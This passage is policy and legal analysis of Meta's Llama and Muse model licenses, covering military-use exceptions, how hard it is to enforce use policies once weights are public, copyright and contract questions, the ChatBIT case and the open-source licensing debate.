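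Meta made similar exceptions for Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In September 2025 it extended access to France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, and to NATO and EU institutions. These exceptions did not change the policy. Llama 4's version appeared five months after the first announcement, and its military item matches Llama 3.2's word for word.

It is normal in contracts for a licensor to give one party a permission that it denies to others, who remain bound by the restriction. But in practice, the item now means that military users need Meta's consent, rather than that military use is prohibited outright.

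It is harder to say whether the item still expresses a judgment about safety. Meta could fairly reply that many dangerous things are legal only for authorized people, as opioids are for pharmacists, and that armed forces under democratic control answer to courts and parliaments. But pharmacists qualify under published rules, while the policy contains no criteria for an exception. The item also appears under a heading about activities that risk death or bodily harm, and planning a military operation carries that risk whoever does it. Meta's exceptions therefore depend on which governments it trusts. Meta acknowledged this in its announcement, which presented the decision partly as a way to help the United States and its allies lead in AI.

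Under Meta's FAQ, even a certified grid operator may not use Llama to operate critical infrastructure, while a defense contractor with Meta's permission is exempt from the ban on military use.

Meta invites case-by-case requests for prohibited uses in its FAQ, so the grid operator could still apply. An army outside the named countries could do the same, as could a charity that wants help with records of cleared minefields but worries that the words "related to" might rule this out. The FAQ doesn't explain how Meta decides, so applicants can't judge their chances.

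### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

Until the Muse models, Meta used one kind of license for every major open release. In August 2026, it released Muse Glimmer with open weights under Apache 2.0, a standard software license that lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the model, including commercially. The license has conditions such as keeping copyright notices and marking changed files, but no list of prohibited uses.

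Baseten, a company that hosts models, nevertheless describes these permissions as "subject to its terms and usage policy". That could refer to a separate document or to the terms of a hosting service. Unlike the Llama licenses, Apache 2.0 does not incorporate a use policy. Someone who receives Glimmer under Apache 2.0 alone makes none of the promises that a Llama licensee makes, including the promise to tell users about known dangers. Ordinary law still applies.

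Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October 2026. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) explains that it is the open-weight release of Muse Spark 1.2. It has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Meta wrote a new Muse Model License for it instead of using Apache 2.0, and the license's "limited commercial terms" let many developers use the model without paying. "Many" implies that some developers need other terms, but Meta's announcement gives no threshold like the 700 million monthly users in the Llama licenses. The announcement also doesn't mention a use policy, so it leaves open whether the prohibitions in the Llama policy have a successor.

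In the announcement, Meta said it gave Muse Spark Open additional safety post-training, which shapes a model's answers after it has learned to predict text, because the model's weights are open. A company can filter requests and watch for abuse on its own service, but once someone downloads the weights, the new operator decides whether to install any filters. Meta must therefore train any caution it wants the model to have into the weights. Meta reported "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and said that the model met the company's internal thresholds for the most severe risks. It put the detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report later.

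The same release made that caution easier to change. PyTorch announced that it supports training Muse Spark Open with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the two methods the guide recommends for fitting a model to a content policy. A developer can use them to make the model stricter for children or to remove refusals altogether. Meta has not given developers the same freedom with Muse Wonder, a more advanced model it launched shortly before. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wants to keep Wonder proprietary.

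## Whether the policy can be enforced once the weights are public

Klyman's survey of use policies distinguishes 127 categories of prohibited use. Developers of closed models prohibited 20 of them on average, fewer than developers of open models. Klyman suggests several reasons, including that a long list puts little burden on an open developer because it often can't enforce the list against individual users.

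To enforce the Llama policy, Meta has to learn of a breach, identify the user, have a legal claim against that user, and obtain an effective remedy. For example, if a marketing firm runs Llama on its own computers to write fake hotel reviews, which the policy prohibits, Meta would first have to learn that Llama wrote the reviews and trace them to the firm.

### Finding the breach and the user

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and close accounts. For example, OpenAI banned a developer who had used its model to imitate the presidential candidate Dean Phillips in conversations with voters (Henderson and Lemley, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, 2024). But once someone has downloaded a Llama model, Meta cannot see the inputs or outputs unless the user publishes them or sends them to Meta, according to the company's FAQ.

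Meta therefore depends on journalists, researchers, victims and disgruntled employees to learn of violations. A hotel owner may notice a burst of suspicious reviews, but nothing in a review shows which model wrote it. Meta would probably learn of the firm behind them only if someone inside it talked. Meta is more likely to discover violations in products that display "Built with Llama", as the license requires, but the worst offenders are unlikely to display it.

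Some breaches are visible even though whoever is responsible stays anonymous. If they rented their computers from a cloud company, that company would know who paid. Meta could ask a court to order the company to identify them, but it would need a legal claim.

### Whether the user agreed

Meta's simplest claim is breach of contract. Anyone who downloads Llama from an official repository has to click to accept the license, and US courts usually enforce such agreements. If the marketing firm got its copy this way, it promised not to use Llama to write fake reviews.

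The firm may instead have taken a copy someone else uploaded. Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload models with the license terms changed or missing. Meta's license treats use alone as acceptance, but a court would ask whether the firm had reasonable notice of the terms. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that US courts have generally been skeptical of linked terms that nobody has to accept. Meta could still pursue the uploader for leaving out the license, but that wouldn't stop the reviews.

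Federal copyright law may block enforcement of even a valid contract, because it overrides some state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Courts disagree about how far this rule, called preemption, extends. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago held that a simple contract between two parties is not preempted. In 2022, the federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim by Genius, a lyrics website, that Google had broken the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. In 2024, a federal judge in California ruled that X, formerly Twitter, could not use its terms to stop a company from collecting and selling public posts.

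The use policy is more likely to be enforceable than the terms in the Genius and X cases, because most of its prohibitions concern harm rather than copying. Henderson and Lemley think narrow, specific restrictions on harmful uses are the most likely to survive. A ban on fake reviews fits that description fairly well. The license's rule that some models' names must begin with "Llama" is more open to challenge, because it governs what people do when they build on and distribute the model.

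### Whether copyright covers the weights

Copyright binds even people who never agreed to a license, so it would give Meta a claim against those who took mirrored copies, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that model weights qualify. US copyright requires a human author, and the Copyright Office considers whether a person exercised creative control over the work. Meta's engineers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. The weights also work like a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and copyright does not protect procedures.

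Meta's best argument that copyright protects the weights is probably a comparison with ordinary software. Copyright covers a compiled program even though people can't easily read its ones and zeros. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any comparable form. Meta could argue instead that the weights are a protected compilation of the training data. That would be awkward for an AI company, since authors who sue such companies also contend that the models contain their work. Chae and colleagues call the question unsettled, though they too think protection is unlikely.

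If the weights did qualify, Meta would still have to show that the use policy is a condition of the license. A licensee who violates a condition can be liable for copyright infringement, while one who breaks a mere promise, or covenant, is liable only under the contract. Two appeals court cases mark out the difference:

- In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a company copied open-source software for model railroads without following the license's terms on credit and on marking changes. The court treated those terms as conditions that copyright law could enforce.
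- In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), players of World of Warcraft used a program that played the game for them, which the game's terms forbade. The court held that they had broken a promise but had not infringed copyright, because the ban had too little connection to the rights that copyright protects.

The fake reviews look more like the second case. Writing them harms travelers and rival hotels, but it has little to do with Meta's right to control copying. The Llama 3.2 license also requires disputes to be heard in California courts, and *MDY* binds the federal courts there. Meta might strengthen its copyright claim by terminating the license first, so that any further copying would be unlicensed. That would help only if copyright protects the weights.

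Laws against hacking offer Meta little help in enforcing the policy. Llama 3.2's policy bans bypassing safety measures, but Henderson and Lemley consider it a stretch to call training out the model's refusals unauthorized access, because Meta has already handed over the whole model. The Copyright Office has also taken the position that getting around a model's guardrails does not violate the federal ban on circumventing access controls.

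### What Meta could obtain

If Meta wins its contract claim against the marketing firm, it can end the license and demand that the firm delete its copy, but the firm could keep it, download another or switch to Muse Glimmer, which has no list of prohibited uses. A court could order the firm to stop, and disobeying that order would have serious consequences for a business with an office and a bank account, but much less serious ones for an anonymous operator abroad.

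Damages would be hard to calculate because Meta charges nothing for the license and the people hurt by the reviews are travelers and hotels. Henderson and Lemley find it unclear what remedies AI companies could seek. California's AI Transparency Act still relies on licenses, requiring AI companies to revoke one within 96 hours of discovering that the licensee has disabled a system's ability to mark its output as machine-made. A licensee that has the weights can keep running the model after revocation, though it would no longer be licensed to do so.

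The license also requires licensees to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use of Llama, so if a hotel sued Meta over the reviews, Meta could try to make the marketing firm pay. Klyman criticizes this arrangement for shifting responsibility to users, some of whom can't realistically carry it. A vulnerable person who asks a chatbot about self-harm, for instance, is poorly placed to police its answers.

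After the first LLaMA leaked in 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown requests to sites that hosted unofficial copies of the weights. It gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the requests. As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no AI developer that had gone to court to enforce responsible-use terms, even against clear misuse.

Part of the reason may be that a lawsuit could hurt Meta whether it won or lost. A win could strengthen website terms, which companies that train on other people's websites have reason to avoid, and Meta trains models on large amounts of data. A loss could weaken the terms that protect Facebook and Instagram, and Meta has sued a company for collecting data from those services.

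### ChatBIT

The best-known apparent breach of the policy involves China's military. In a June 2024 paper, six researchers described ChatBIT, a military chatbot based on Llama. Two of their three institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the People's Liberation Army's leading research body, according to *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, the Ghanaian Times' reprint of the Reuters report that brought the paper to wide attention that November. GZERO Media's *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers* reports that the team built ChatBIT for dialogue and question answering on military subjects.

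This use of Llama was unusually easy to detect, and the people responsible were unusually easy to identify, because the researchers published their work under their own names. If they had not published it, Meta might never have known.

The legal claim is less certain, partly because accounts differ on which model the team used. Reuters names Llama 2 13B, while The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* names Llama-13B, and both generations included a 13B model. If the team used Llama 2, the policy's ban on military uses plainly covers a military chatbot. If the team used the first LLaMA, the earlier research license applied, and anyone who took the leaked copy may never have accepted that license. Even with Llama 2, Meta would need to show that the team agreed to the license or had notice of it.

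The remedy is the weakest part of enforcement. Meta could declare the license terminated and demand deletion, but it couldn't check whether the institutes complied. A California judgment against bodies under the Chinese military would be very hard to enforce in China. Profit's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* reports that William Hannas of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Reuters he didn't see how anyone could keep China out, because the best AI scientists in China and the United States collaborated too much.

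The ChatBIT case is strong evidence that the policy is hard to enforce once the weights are public. Meta had about as much information as it could hope for and still had no practical way to get the model back. The case doesn't show that Llama gave China's military an important capability, since the model was small and Reuters described its military applications as potential.

### How far the terms travel

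A use policy can influence only people who know about it. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 models most downloaded as of January 2026 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Almost all had a model card and 85% stated a license, but only 106 (21.2%) cited a use policy. Most of the models had permissive licenses such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which don't limit use.

These figures cover all developers, so they don't measure how often Llama's own terms get lost. Meta's models do better than most because their license includes the policy, but the terms can still get lost when other people alter a model and pass it on. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek has distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. They carry the permissive MIT license but are also subject to the license of whatever model they started from, so a developer who reads only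 the MIT license could easily miss a list of prohibited uses.

A later user may receive a Llama model without Meta's terms and without the refusals Meta trained into it, since fine-tuning can remove those refusals.

Little is known about what developers do when they find a breach. Klyman's earlier post noted that in the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their use policies, and two gave users any justification for enforcement. By the May 2024 edition, 10 of 14 disclosed at least some high-level details, seven said whether they justify their decisions, and eight said whether users can appeal. Some of this improvement may come from a change in method, because the 2024 edition used reports that the companies supplied. Even Google, which can monitor the models it runs on its own servers, disclosed that it had taken no enforcement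 action under its generative AI policy.

### Compliance without a lawsuit

Defenders of the policy can accept nearly all of this and still think the policy works. Most users don't want to run scams or build weapons, so the policy mainly has to guide people who are willing to follow it. Klyman expects private companies to comply because breaking the terms exposes them to legal risk. Legal uncertainty may even help, since a bank's lawyers would rather advise against a prohibited use than have the bank become the test case for whether weights have copyright protection. The marketing firm might drop its fake reviews if a large client asked for written assurance that it complied with its software licenses.

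Hosting companies can do some of the enforcement that Meta can't. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and many others offer Llama on their own servers, and Meta's FAQ says they may add their own terms. These companies can refuse service to customers who break those terms. Chae and colleagues also want sites such as Hugging Face to remove models that people repeatedly misuse, and to make users acknowledge safety information before downloading a model.

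Klyman found little evidence that companies hosting models use the available tools to enforce each developer's policy. Amazon distributes models from at least seven developers, whose policies differ noticeably. Many hosts don't want to read their customers' conversations, and customers would have good reason to object if they did. Hosts also can't police copies on private machines, where a determined offender would probably go.

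The policy can also set a standard for people Meta never deals with. Klyman cites a count of more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face that used the Llama 2 license. Chae and colleagues proposed a revised Apache license for open-weight models and attached Meta's Llama 4 use policy, which they thought "aligns well with current industry standards".

This is good evidence of influence, but copying the whole Llama 4 policy would also copy its faults, including the vague ban on heavy machinery and the paragraph that withholds multimodal models from European developers. A general-purpose license doesn't need that paragraph, so anyone who uses the proposal should edit the policy first. Reuse of the text also doesn't show that anyone behaves differently. Many of those 3,000 models presumably carry the license because their developers started from Llama 2 and had to keep it.

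### The burden on careful users and the open source objection

If the policy works mainly through voluntary compliance, it mainly burdens people who comply. Klyman gives the example of a robotics company that uses Llama 2 to turn spoken instructions into commands for a robot. Meta could plausibly claim that the company breached the heavy machinery item, even if the robot does nothing more dangerous than stack boxes. A careful company might pay for another model or abandon the project, while a scammer with the same weights ignores the policy. Safety researchers have a similar problem. A study of seven major developers found that none gave researchers a comprehensive exemption from its use policy. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking companies not to enforce their policies disproportionately against safety research.

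Advocates of open source object to use restrictions on principle. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term, does not accept licenses that discriminate against fields of endeavor, as a ban on military or nuclear applications does. The organization's Stefano Maffulli wrote two days after Llama 2's release that its license was not open source. The Free Software Foundation's definition of free software likewise includes the freedom to run a program for any purpose. The critics are right that the license is not open source, and Meta comes close to conceding this in its FAQ, where it answers the question of whether Llama models are open source by saying that they have a "bespoke commercial license".

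Whether use restrictions are a good idea is a separate question. Supporters of behavioral licenses, which allow free copying but restrict harmful uses, argue that a general-purpose model differs from a library of code because the same weights can tutor a child or write fraudulent emails. If a license permits every use, they say, the developer has no legal basis for objecting to any of them. Chae and colleagues add that standard licenses fit models poorly because they barely cover fine-tuning, training data or a model's output. They also argue that clear rules would help researchers know what they may do.

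That last argument depends on clear rules, and the Llama policy is often unclear. Supporters have a stronger case for a short list of specific harms with an exception for good-faith research. Such a list would still not meet the open source definition, but it would burden far fewer careful users.

The label matters in Europe because the EU's AI Act exempts models under a free and open-source license from some duties to give documentation to companies that build on them. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes of models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. A developer that adds use restrictions may therefore have to consider whether its license still qualifies for the exemption, as well as whether users will comply with it.

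Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid. Public authorities can act without proving that anyone accepted a license. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that used altered open models to make sexual images of people without their consent, while the developers of those models had brought no such suit. But legislation can't replace everything in a use policy, because private terms can forbid some speech that a statute could not. The First Amendment limits how far US lawmakers can restrict hate speech and disinformation.
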